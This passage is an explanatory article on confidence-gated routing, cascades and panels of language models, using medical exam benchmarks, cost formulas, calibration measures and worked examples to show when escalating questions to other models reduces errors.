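# Confidence-gated routing between language models: when asking several models reduces errors

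## What is confidence-gated routing between language models?

Confidence-gated routing is a way of answering questions with several language models. A primary model answers every question first. If its confidence is high, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise, the system sends the question to several other models and combines their answers. The hope is that models from different developers make different mistakes because they were trained on different text, so when one is wrong, another is often right. Researchers have tested the idea mainly on multiple-choice exam questions, many of them medical.

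Such a system has three parts. The first is the gate, a rule for deciding whether to keep the primary model's answer. The simplest gate compares a number *s*, the model's confidence, with a threshold *t*. If *s* is at least *t*, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise it escalates the question, which means sending it to other models. These models are the peers, and together they form the second part, the panel. Each peer gives a candidate answer without seeing the others'. The third part is a final step that turns the candidate answers into one. This step can be a plain vote or another call to a language model, the final reasoner, which reads the question again with the candidate answers. Often the primary model is also the final reasoner, as in the medical question-answering system that Elshaer and Rashed (2025) present in *CURE*.

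### One question from start to finish

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. In one question, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. He has no rash or lesions. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme that those cells release, but a urine culture grows nothing. The question asks for the most likely cause and offers *Chlamydia trachomatis*, systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The right answer is chlamydia. At least a third of men with a chlamydial infection of the urethra have no evident signs of inflammation there, and their urine generally looks like this patient's.

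The question is real, but the following run is invented. Suppose the primary model answers tuberculosis, a plausible mistake because white cells in the urine with a negative culture are also a textbook sign of tuberculosis of the urinary tract. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.55, which is below the gate's threshold of 0.80, so the system escalates the question to three peer models without showing them the primary model's answer. Two choose chlamydia and one chooses tuberculosis. A vote among the peers would return chlamydia, but counting the primary model's answer would produce a tie, so the system's designer has to decide whose answers count. Here, a final reasoner reviews the case with both candidate answers. It returns chlamydia because tuberculosis usually develops slowly, which fits poorly with the three-day history and recent exposure.

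This revision is beneficial because it changed a wrong answer to a right one. The same steps could have produced a harmful revision, changing a right answer to a wrong one, if the primary model had picked chlamydia with 0.55 confidence and two of the peers had picked tuberculosis. If the primary model had picked tuberculosis with 95% confidence, the gate would have accepted the wrong answer without consulting the peers.

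### Routers, cascades, ensembles and debate

The word "routing" covers several designs that differ in when they choose a model and how many they ask. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) separates routers from cascades. A router uses only the question to pick one model before any answer exists. A cascade runs a small, cheaper model first and moves to a larger, more expensive one only if the first answer looks inadequate. Confidence-gated routing, despite its name, is closer to a cascade because its gate usually acts on an answer the primary model has already given, though some systems ask the model to rate its confidence before it answers. Unlike the usual cascade, its next step is to consult several models at once, and these need not be stronger than the first.

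An ensemble usually asks every model every question and combines the answers. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term for routers and cascades, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses. A confidence-gated system uses an ensemble only for questions where confidence is low.

Mixture-of-agents arranges models in layers. Each model in a layer reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one, and a final model merges the results. The basic form has no gate. In debate, the models read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. In the medical example, by contrast, the peers each answered once, separately, and only the final reasoner saw more than one answer.

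### Origins

Confidence gating is much older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an item. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) takes Chow's rule as the starting point for the confidence thresholds in present-day cascades. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of *d*. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so answering is no worse than refusing when 1 − *p* ≤ *d*, or *p* ≥ 1 − *d*. If the penalty for a refusal is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.80. The rule assumes that *p* is the true probability, but a language model's estimate of its own confidence may be inaccurate.

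In a medical or legal service, refusing would normally mean deferring, where the system withholds its answer and hands the question to a person. (Gupta and colleagues use "defer" for passing a question to a larger model, which is escalation.) Computer-vision researchers had been building cascades since at least 2001, and FrugalGPT applied the idea to large language models in 2023. It tries a fixed list of models in turn. A small trained model scores each answer for reliability, and the system returns the first answer whose score clears the threshold for that step. LLM-Blender, also from 2023, had a panel and a final step but no gate. It queries several models, ranks their outputs by comparing them in pairs, and fuses the best into one response. Mixture-of-agents followed in 2024.

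### Three medical benchmarks

Three public question sets recur in the medical evidence.

- MedQA has 12,723 English questions from the US medical licensing exam and from mock tests, each with four options, and many describe a patient at length.
- MedMCQA, which Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) introduced in a paper of the same name, has 193,155 mostly short four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams and mock tests, across 21 subjects.
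- PubMedQA, from Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, gives a research question and the abstract of the study that asked it, minus the conclusion, and wants "yes", "no" or "maybe"; experts labelled 1,000 of these questions.

Scores on all three have risen since publication, though unevenly. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) is the source of the recent figures in the table. It ran fourteen models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, but no Claude or Gemini model.

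| Benchmark | Best score when published | Best of fourteen models, September 2026 | Human expert reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA (English) | 36.7% (2020) | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| MedMCQA | 47% (2022) | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| PubMedQA | 68.1% (2019) | 81.6% | 78.0% |

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an older suite of medical question sets as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models have little room to improve on it. In the September figures, this is true only of MedQA. Scores on PubMedQA have barely changed since GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023. A saturated benchmark is a poor test of a gated system because a primary model that already scores 94.7% leaves only about one question in twenty for the panel to correct.

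Elshaer and Rashed describe PubMedQA as a yes/no set, but 11% of its expert-labelled answers are "maybe". A score on a two-answer version would not be comparable with other PubMedQA scores.

The multiple-choice format also inflates the models' accuracy. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options on MedQA, MedMCQA and a smaller set called MedBullets, the mean accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The format also makes a panel easy to run, because two models agree if they pick the same letter. With free text, a person or a program has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

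### Saving money and avoiding errors

People build gates to spend less and to make fewer mistakes, but a gate that saves money can fail to reduce mistakes.

Gupta and colleagues give the average cost per question in a two-model cascade as *c*₁ + *D* × *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the small and large models and *D* is the share of questions passed to the large one. If the small model costs 1, the large one costs 10 and a fifth of the questions are passed on, the average cost is 3, compared with 10 if the large model answered every question. The cascade succeeds if its accuracy comes close to the large model's, even if it doesn't exceed it.

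Suppose the primary model is one of the best available and costs 10 per question, and each escalated question also needs two peers and a final reasoner at 10 each. If a fifth of the questions are escalated, the average cost is 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 per question. That is less than asking every model every time, but 60% more than using the primary model alone. The extra cost is justified only if the system makes fewer errors than its best member.

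Asking several models does not by itself guarantee fewer errors. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested a majority vote of twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. The vote scored 88.0% and the best single model 88.3%, a difference well within chance, but the vote cost 10.2 times as much. Even the best four-model committee, which they chose using results from the same questions, reached only 89.4%, at 3.1 times the cost of the single model. All twelve models were right on 47% of the questions, where the eleven extra calls could not improve the answer. They conclude that several models are better used for routing and checking, for instance by consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain, although their experiment did not test that.

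Choosing one model per question does not always reduce errors either. In *MedRouter* (2026), the best single model scored 65.2% on MedQA, while an ensemble of all the models in the pool scored 61.6% and three trained routers scored between 57.7% and 62.5%. But on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, the same routers scored 70.0% to 71.6%, beating the best single model's 67.0%.

The more important difference is that an unnecessary escalation can lose a correct answer in a panel of equals, whereas in a cost-saving cascade it mostly wastes money, because the second model is better than the first on most kinds of question. The gate in a panel therefore has to find the questions that the other models would answer better. These are fewer than the questions on which the primary model has low confidence, because some questions are hard for every model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*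 (2026), a study of escalation from small models to large ones in several languages, addresses this problem that low confidence may not reflect the benefit of asking a larger model.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment that sent roughly the least confident tenth of answers from a model called Jev to a second model. The gain varied by task. On Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual knowledge test, using a GPT model that was stronger overall as the second model raised accuracy from 89.57% to 92.73%. Sending a random selection of answers raised it only to 90.22%, so selecting by confidence helped. On two other tasks, the better of two receiving models added only 0.40 points for comparing pairs of responses and 0.68 points for rating summaries.

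### The basic measures

Ten invented answers from a primary model, in order of confidence, are enough to show how researchers score a gate.

| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, here seven in ten, or 70%. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 0.80, about 80% are right. The average confidence in the table is 0.77, so this model is overconfident by 7 points. (With more data one would group the answers by confidence and compare within each group, because overconfidence in one range can hide underconfidence in another.)

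Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. For a primary model behind a gate, coverage is the share of its answers that pass the gate. With the threshold at 0.75, six of the ten answers pass and one of the six is wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 17%, compared with an error rate of 30% without a gate. Raising the threshold to 0.91 reduces selective risk to zero, but only three answers pass. Both numbers are needed to judge a system, because it can reach almost any selective risk by answering very few questions.

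AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the signal gives a random wrong answer lower confidence than a random right one. The three wrong answers and seven right ones in the table make 21 pairs, and the wrong answer has the lower confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 76%. Guessing would give 50%. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, halving all of them would leave it at 76% but make the calibration much worse. A gate whose threshold can be tuned on past questions needs a good ordering, but a rule like Chow's, which treats the confidence as the actual probability of being right, also needs good calibration.

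A confidence estimator with a high AUROC can still let errors through. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports an AUROC of 89.8% for an estimator tested on 1,006 benchmark questions, in a simulated telehealth service that sends the most confident answers straight to patients. The language model got 454 questions wrong, and 26 of those wrong answers (5.7%) had a confidence above 0.8. This percentage is not the selective risk, which is 26 divided by the number of all answers sent out, right or wrong.

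Self-consistency samples one model several times on the same question and returns the most common answer. The share of samples that gave this answer, called agreement, can serve as the gate's confidence score *s*. If five samples on the urination case give tuberculosis three times and chlamydia twice, the answer is tuberculosis and the agreement is 60%. A gate can also use agreement between different models, as agreement-based cascading does. Repeated sampling detects inconsistent answers, but it misses an error that the model repeats in every sample.

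None of these measures captures how accurately the panel will answer the questions it receives. At a threshold of 0.75, the gate in the table escalates four questions, two of which the primary model had already answered correctly. The panel can therefore correct up to two wrong answers, but it can also replace up to two correct answers with wrong ones.

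## When can escalating a question reduce errors at all?

Escalation affects accuracy only when it changes whether the answer is right. If the primary model's answer and the final answer are both right, or both wrong, the system has paid for extra calls and gained nothing. What remains is the balance of beneficial and harmful revisions:

net gain = beneficial revisions − harmful revisions

Suppose the gate escalates *W* questions that the primary model got wrong and *R* that it got right. If the panel corrects a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, escalation reduces the number of errors by *rW* − *hR*. Questions that aren't escalated keep the primary model's answer, so no panel can correct the primary model's confident errors.

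### A worked example

Of 1,000 questions, the primary model gets 800 right. The gate escalates 250 questions, of which the model had answered 120 wrong and 130 right. The panel corrects 40% of the wrong answers and replaces 10% of the right ones with wrong ones, so the system gains 48 correct answers and loses 13. Accuracy rises from 80% to 83.5%.

This panel could spoil many more right answers and still reduce errors, since the gain would disappear only if it spoiled 48 of the 130 right answers, or about 37%. Of the primary model's 200 errors, 80 passed the gate and never reached the panel, so even a perfect panel would bring accuracy to only 92%. Real panels fall short of that because some questions are too hard for every model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that when a cascade replaces a weaker model's verdict with a stronger one's, the replacement can't repair an error that both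 models make.

The table runs the same panel behind four different gates.

| Questions escalated | Wrong | Right | Repaired | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 with low confidence | 120 | 130 | 48 | 13 | 83.5% |
| 250 at random | 50 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 80.0% |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 80 | 80 | 80.0% |
| Only the 200 errors (an ideal gate) | 200 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 88.0% |

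With a random gate, the panel gains nothing. It also gains nothing if it answers every question, because over the whole set it is exactly as accurate as the primary model. All of the 3.5 points therefore come from choosing which questions to escalate. (The table keeps the panel's two rates fixed, which flatters the low-confidence gate somewhat. Questions that the primary model finds hard are often hard for other models too, so a real panel would probably repair fewer of them and spoil more.)

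Equivalently, escalation reduces errors if the primary model's accuracy on the escalated questions is below *r*/(*r* + *h*), a threshold that *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives for rounds of debate between models. Here the threshold is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. The primary model is 52% accurate on the questions the low-confidence gate selects, so escalating them helps, while its accuracy on the random gate's questions is exactly 80%, the break-even point. With a better primary model, the same panel can add more errors than it removes. If the primary model got 85% of the escalated questions right and the panel's rates stayed the same, every 100 escalations would repair 6 answers and spoil 8.5.

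In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) measured a case where the gate was good at finding errors but the second step added more. They classified the sentiment of news articles towards a named person or organisation. On SentiCoref, a Slovenian dataset, the primary classifier was wrong on 20% of all predictions but on 42% of the least confident tenth, so its confidence did help locate errors. That tenth held 216 predictions, 90 of them wrong. Replacing them with a second classifier's predictions repaired 24 and spoiled 59. By the formula, the break-even accuracy for this second classifier was 36%, but the primary classifier was right on 58% of the selected predictions. When a language model, Gemma 3 27B, reconsidered the same predictions, its best version repaired 11 and spoiled 9. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities helped on an English dataset,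 so the loss was specific to this pairing on SentiCoref.

A random gate is a useful control in real experiments too. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 49.5% on 8,398 questions, and one with 1.7 billion scored 67.5%. Sending the larger model the fifth of questions on which the smaller one was least certain raised accuracy to 53.9%, while sending it a random fifth gave 53.0%. So 3.5 of the 4.4 points came from using a better model, a gain that a panel of equally accurate models would not have, and only 0.9 came from choosing questions by the smaller model's uncertainty.

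### The optimal rule for escalating

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out which questions a two-model cascade should escalate. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the primary model is right on a particular question and *p*₂ the probability that the second model is right. Let *c* be the cost of escalating, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. Keeping the primary model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − *p*₁. Escalating has an expected loss of 1 − *p*₂ + *c*. The best policy is therefore to escalate when

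*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*

If an error costs $10 and an escalation costs $0.50, *c* is 0.05, and a question is worth escalating if the second model's probability of being right is more than 5 percentage points higher than the first's. The same rule applies to a panel of models if *p*₂ is the probability that the panel's combined answer is right.

A gate based only on *p*₁ can escalate the wrong questions. Suppose the primary model has a 55% chance of being right on one question and the panel has a 60% chance, while on a second question their chances are 70% and 90%. Escalation adds 5 percentage points on the first question and 20 on the second. With *c* at 0.10, only the second is worth escalating, but a confidence threshold of 0.60 would escalate only the first.

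A confidence threshold is still often good enough. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that it matches the optimal rule whenever sorting questions by *p*₁ gives the same order as sorting them by *p*₁ − *p*₂. In the simplest case, the second model is equally reliable on every question. If *p*₂ is always 0.90 and *c* is 0.05, for example, the rule is to escalate whenever *p*₁ is below 0.85. If *p*₂ is always 1, it becomes Chow's rule, with the escalation penalty *c* in place of the penalty for refusing to answer. A threshold also works if the panel is less accurate on questions where the primary model is less accurate, provided that the panel's accuracy falls more slowly. These results assume that the gate uses the true *p*₁, but a real gate has only an estimate.

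The condition fails when the second model is a specialist. In one experiment, the primary model was a general image classifier, and the second was trained on photographs of dogs plus a small fraction of the other images. Escalating whenever the primary model had low confidence sent many kinds of difficult pictures to the dog classifier, including many on which it was less accurate than the primary model. A rule that compared the two models' confidence did much better because it escalated mainly dogs. That rule had almost no advantage when the second model was trained on the full range of images.

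Label noise wastes escalations in a different way. If the recorded answer to a question is arbitrary, the primary model may have low confidence, but escalation cannot help because every model can match that answer only by chance. The researchers created this situation by scrambling the training labels of up to 25 of 100 image classes. A benchmark question with a wrong answer key would have the same effect.

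Confidence can also be misleading when the test questions differ from the training data. In the third experiment, 50 or 75 of the 100 classes had only 50 training images each instead of 500, but all classes were equally common in the test. The larger model was more accurate on images from the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence could not be used to identify those images.

In all three settings, Jitkrittum and colleagues did better with a small network that used only the primary model's output to estimate how much escalating would help. The network needed held-out examples that both models had answered, and in one run it badly overfitted them. These experiments used only image classifiers. Moslem and Kelleher describe RouteLMT, a router for machine translation that also predicts how much the large model would improve on the small one.

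### When further stages pay

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested these ideas on eight language models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, using five benchmarks that covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half of the questions to search for the best models and thresholds, and the other half to measure the result. Cascades of two models scored 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points higher, on average, than the best single model available for the same money. But the budgets ran from the price of the cheapest model up to the price of the most accurate one, so the most accurate model was too expensive to use alone at nearly all of them. The gains therefore show that a cascade makes good use of a limited budget, not that it makes fewer errors than the best model in the pool.

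Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model was rarely worthwhile. It brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

Bouchard also compared seven scores based on the current model's confidence with two scores trained to predict the benefit of escalating. For two-model cascades, the better benefit score beat the best confidence score on three of the five benchmarks, by at most 0.65 points. This small gain fits the theory that knowing the second model's strengths matters most when they are uneven, since the pool consisted of general-purpose models.

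Why a more accurate confidence score may still not help can be seen from an identity that Bouchard derives for the gain over a random gate, averaged over all escalation rates. For two models it is

*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies of the primary and second models. AUROC₁ measures how well the primary model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC₂ measures how well that same confidence separates the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. If both models are 80% accurate, AUROC₁ is 80% and AUROC₂ is 70%, the average gain is 1.6 points. If AUROC₂ is also 80%, the gain is zero. The gate is then finding questions that are hard for everyone.

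To test this, Bouchard replaced the real confidence scores with simulated ones that had an AUROC of 90%, compared with 63% to 80% for the real ones. When the simulated scores reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. Bouchard then mixed in the general difficulty of each question while holding the AUROC at 90%, and the benefit of the third model disappeared. In the most extreme version, the gate did 1.1 points worse than a random one on MATH, a set of competition problems. These cascades called one model at a time, so the results on depth offer little guidance on how many peers to put on a panel. The identity, however, also holds for a panel's combined answer.

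In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) prove a related formula for a single threshold, and it explains where the gain in the worked example came from. The low-confidence gate caught 120 errors, 70 more than a random gate would have. But the panel got 85 of the 250 escalated questions wrong, 35 more than it would have on a random 250. The escalated questions were harder for the panel too, which cancelled half of the gate's advantage and left a net gain of 35 correct answers.

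### A stronger model or more samples

The money for a panel could instead buy a stronger primary model. Zellinger and Thomson compared the two options by putting a dollar price on each error. They tested Qwen3 235B-A22B on 250 of the hardest MATH questions, both alone and as the second stage behind each of three less accurate models. If speed didn't matter, sending every question straight to Qwen3 was generally better once an error cost more than about $0.10. For medical diagnosis, they used malpractice payouts to estimate the price of an error at $333. This estimate leaves out harm to patients who never sue. At such prices, the cost of a model call is negligible, and they advise using the most powerful model available.

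In one exception, a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B beat Qwen3 alone in most of the tested scenarios, even with errors priced at $10,000. At that price, the cascade could only have won by making no more errors than Qwen3, although Llama did poorly on its own. The researchers attribute this to Llama's skill at judging whether its own answers were right. The same model graded all the answers in the experiment, which may have inflated the measure of that skill, though they expect the effect to be small.

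The other simple option is to draw more samples from the same model. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports self-consistency results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Going from one sample to sixteen raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 70.1% to 80.9%, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B from 90.1% to 93.4%. Here, using the stronger model was better than sampling the weaker one more. One answer from the 7B model used 285 tokens, while sixteen from the 1.5B model used 4,749. If the compute per token grows in proportion to a model's size, the 7B model was 9 points more accurate with less than a third of the compute.

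Extra samples help less as models improve. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) gives the example of a model that already solves 98% of a 500-problem subset of MATH in one attempt. Adaptive-Consistency, an earlier method, gates sampling by stopping when the answers converge, and it used up to 7.9 times fewer samples with almost no loss of accuracy.

Sampling one model repeatedly cannot remove an error that the model keeps making, which is the main argument for using different models instead. Liu (2026) found in *LLMs as a Jury* that four models from different developers, answering once each, beat a vote over 32 samples from one model. In an exploratory test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, however, mixing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B made the errors less alike but raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 points on 250 questions.

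### What a fair comparison requires

Many published gains come from comparing a system that makes many calls with a single answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which several model instances work on the same task. The system had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model was also allowed several samples. One of the nine studies, by Choi, Zhu and Li, provides an example. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer scored 67.0%, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a plain vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating scored 74.7%. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportions may not hold for the wider literature.

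*PACE* proposes a rule for such comparisons that depends on the claim. To show that a system brings a gain, researchers must show that it beats an alternative that had at least as much of the relevant resource. To show that it brings no gain, they need only find an alternative that did as well with no more of it. The resource can be thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples or calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all of these, so researchers should choose which to match before they see the results.

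Counting calls understates the token use of methods in which models read one another's answers, because those answers add input. A two-round debate among five agents takes ten calls, but it uses as many tokens as 20 independent samples if half of the tokens in an ordinary call are output. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, debate scored 1.5 points below sampling with the same number of tokens, a difference that could be due to chance, and mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below.

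Comparisons at equal token budgets can also mislead. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single-agent system and five multi-agent designs the same allowance of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two benchmarks. An ensemble that split the allowance between independent workers and had a judge pick the best answer averaged about 31%. However, a single call to the Gemini 2.5 models showed far less reasoning than its allowance permitted, while several calls together showed more, so equal allowances did not guarantee equal amounts of thinking. The ensemble's workers were also copies of one model, so the result doesn't show how a panel whose members make different mistakes would perform.

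Under the cost formula from Gupta and colleagues, the system in the worked example costs 17.5 per question if every call costs 10 and each escalation takes three more calls. A fair test would compare it with a single model that costs 17.5 on every question. It would also run the same gate with three more samples from the primary model instead of the panel, which would cost the same and show whether consulting different models mattered. Escalating questions to the panel at random would isolate the gate's contribution, and replacing the final reasoner with a plain vote among the peers would show whether the reasoner is worth the extra call.

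The budget should also include the cost of the gate. If its confidence score requires five samples from the primary model on every question instead of one, the average cost rises from 17.5 to 57.5. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, a score based on rerunning the small model with the answer options in a different order chose better questions to escalate than the free uncertainty score did, raising accuracy to 56.7% instead of 53.9%. But the extra pass cost more than the escalations it guided, and it would have been better to spend that money on escalating more questions with the free score.

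## How can the first model tell that it is unsure?

The gate needs a score that is usually lower when the primary model is wrong. The available scores differ in how much computation they take and what data they require. Some use only the text of the answer. Others use the probabilities the model computed while writing it, which many commercial services don't provide, or the activations inside the network.

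### Signals from one answer

The easiest signal to obtain is stated confidence, which comes from prompting the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is right. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked for a best guess and a number from 0.0 to 1.0, with no explanation. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text and can be crude. In the *ConfidenceBench* tests by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

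Answer probability comes from the model's own calculations. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, the system can take the scores *z* of the option letters and turn them into probabilities:

*p*(option) = exp(*z* of that option) / sum of exp(*z*) over all options

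For the patient with painful urination, the result might be 0.55 for tuberculosis, 0.30 for chlamydia, 0.10 for syphilis and 0.05 for lupus. The confidence score can be the highest probability, 0.55, or the margin between the top two, 0.25. Token entropy uses the whole distribution:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The entropy here is 1.54 bits. It would be 0 if one option had all the probability and 2 bits if all four were equally likely, so higher entropy means lower confidence.

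Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer has a probability of 60% and a forty-token answer 13%, even though the model was equally sure of each token. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities of the tokens, or to compute perplexity, which is the exponential of minus that average. Both signals rank answers in the same order. But averaging can hide the model's doubt about an important word. If a one-token diagnosis has a probability of 0.30 and the other 39 tokens in the answer have 0.99 each, the average corresponds to 0.96 per token.

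P(True) uses one more short call to have the model check its own answer. The prompt includes the answer and the options (A) true and (B) false, and the system reads the probability that the model assigns to the token "A". In one example from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a model answered "yes" when asked whether a Nike shoebox would be too small for a swan, and its P(True) was 0.99.

### Signals from several answers, and trained probes

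Self-consistency needs no access to probabilities, because the system only counts how often the samples agree. Semantic entropy uses the same samples but calculates entropy from the share of samples that gave each answer. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) gives an example in which five samples gave the letters D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 1.92 bits. The two signals can differ slightly. Splits of 3–2 and 3–1–1 both have 60% agreement, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits. When the answers are free text, a program first groups them by meaning.

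A probe learns from past questions which of the model's internal states go with right answers. Chen, Chen and Yen (2026), in *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, trained a small neural network on the activations in the 24th layer of a language model. Its output, P(IK), for "I know", estimates the chance that the model can answer the question. Their cascade kept the smaller model's answer only if P(IK) was high enough and the answer probability met a threshold of 0.90. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, a cascade from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B scored 83.2% and used 36% less compute than the 70B model alone, which scored 83.6%. Without the probe, the gap between the two scores grew from 0.35 to 1.26 points.

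| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens |
| Answer probability, margin, token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Average log-probability, perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Self-consistency, semantic entropy | Text | Several full answers |
| Trained probe | Activations and labelled questions | Almost none after training |

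The best signal varies by model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used four signals to decide when a model should reason at length instead of answering directly. For GPT-OSS-20B, margin and perplexity beat a random gate, while P(True) and stated confidence often did worse than random. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) was the best of the four. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, none beat the random gate consistently. So a designer has to test the signals on the model that will answer the questions.

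### Setting the threshold

A score can be well calibrated and still be useless to a gate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. If it is right on 70% of questions and always gives 70% as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50%.

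A model's confidence estimates can be too high overall and still help distinguish the problems it can solve from those it can't. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The average estimate was 62%, but the model resolved only nine conjectures, or 10%. Its estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 71%. The model resolved 3 of the 8 conjectures that it rated between 80% and 89%, but only 2 of the 42 that it rated between 50% and 59%. A gate could use these estimates with a tuned threshold.

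Tuning a threshold requires questions with known answers. Suppose the primary model answers 200 of them, and the system's owner wants at least 90% of the answers that pass the gate to be right. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Answers that pass | Right | Accuracy | 95% lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 93% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 77 | 96% | 91% |
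| 0.80 | 120 | 112 | 93% | 88% |
| 0.70 | 160 | 144 | 90% | 85% |
| None | 200 | 164 | 82% | 77% |

A threshold of 0.70 is the lowest that reaches 90% measured accuracy, but that accuracy is only an estimate, and the lowest threshold to reach a target often does so by luck. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) argues that a threshold chosen this way will meet its target on new questions only about half the time. In the paper's tests, this method failed to meet the target reliably in 147 of 190 evaluations.

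A safer rule uses the lower bound in the last column. If *c* of *n* accepted answers are right, and every true accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, the true accuracy follows a Beta(*c* + 1, *n* − *c* + 1) distribution. The bound is its fifth percentile, so there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy is higher. The lowest threshold whose bound reaches 90% is 0.90, which accepts only 80 answers instead of 160. Even if every accepted answer is right, the rule needs at least 58 labeled accepted answers for a target of 95% and 298 for a target of 99%. Learn then Test, a related procedure with a formal guarantee, achieved the promised accuracy in all 190 evaluations.

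Such guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the labelled ones. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on English requests to a voice assistant and then applied it to 51 other languages and regional variants. The guarantee of 95% accuracy held in eight of them. A guarantee based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors.

The threshold that gives the best final accuracy may differ from the one that guarantees 90% accuracy. The panel in the earlier worked example repaired 40% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones, so escalation helped only where the primary model was less than 80% accurate. In the table, 20 of the 40 answers with confidence below 0.70 are right, so escalating them helps. Of the 80 answers between 0.70 and 0.90, 67 are right, and escalating those would repair about five and spoil about seven. The best threshold for final accuracy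 is therefore about 0.70, lower than the 0.90 that supports the 90% guarantee. To find the best threshold with real data, the designer has to run the panel on the labelled questions too.

### An audit of self-consistency

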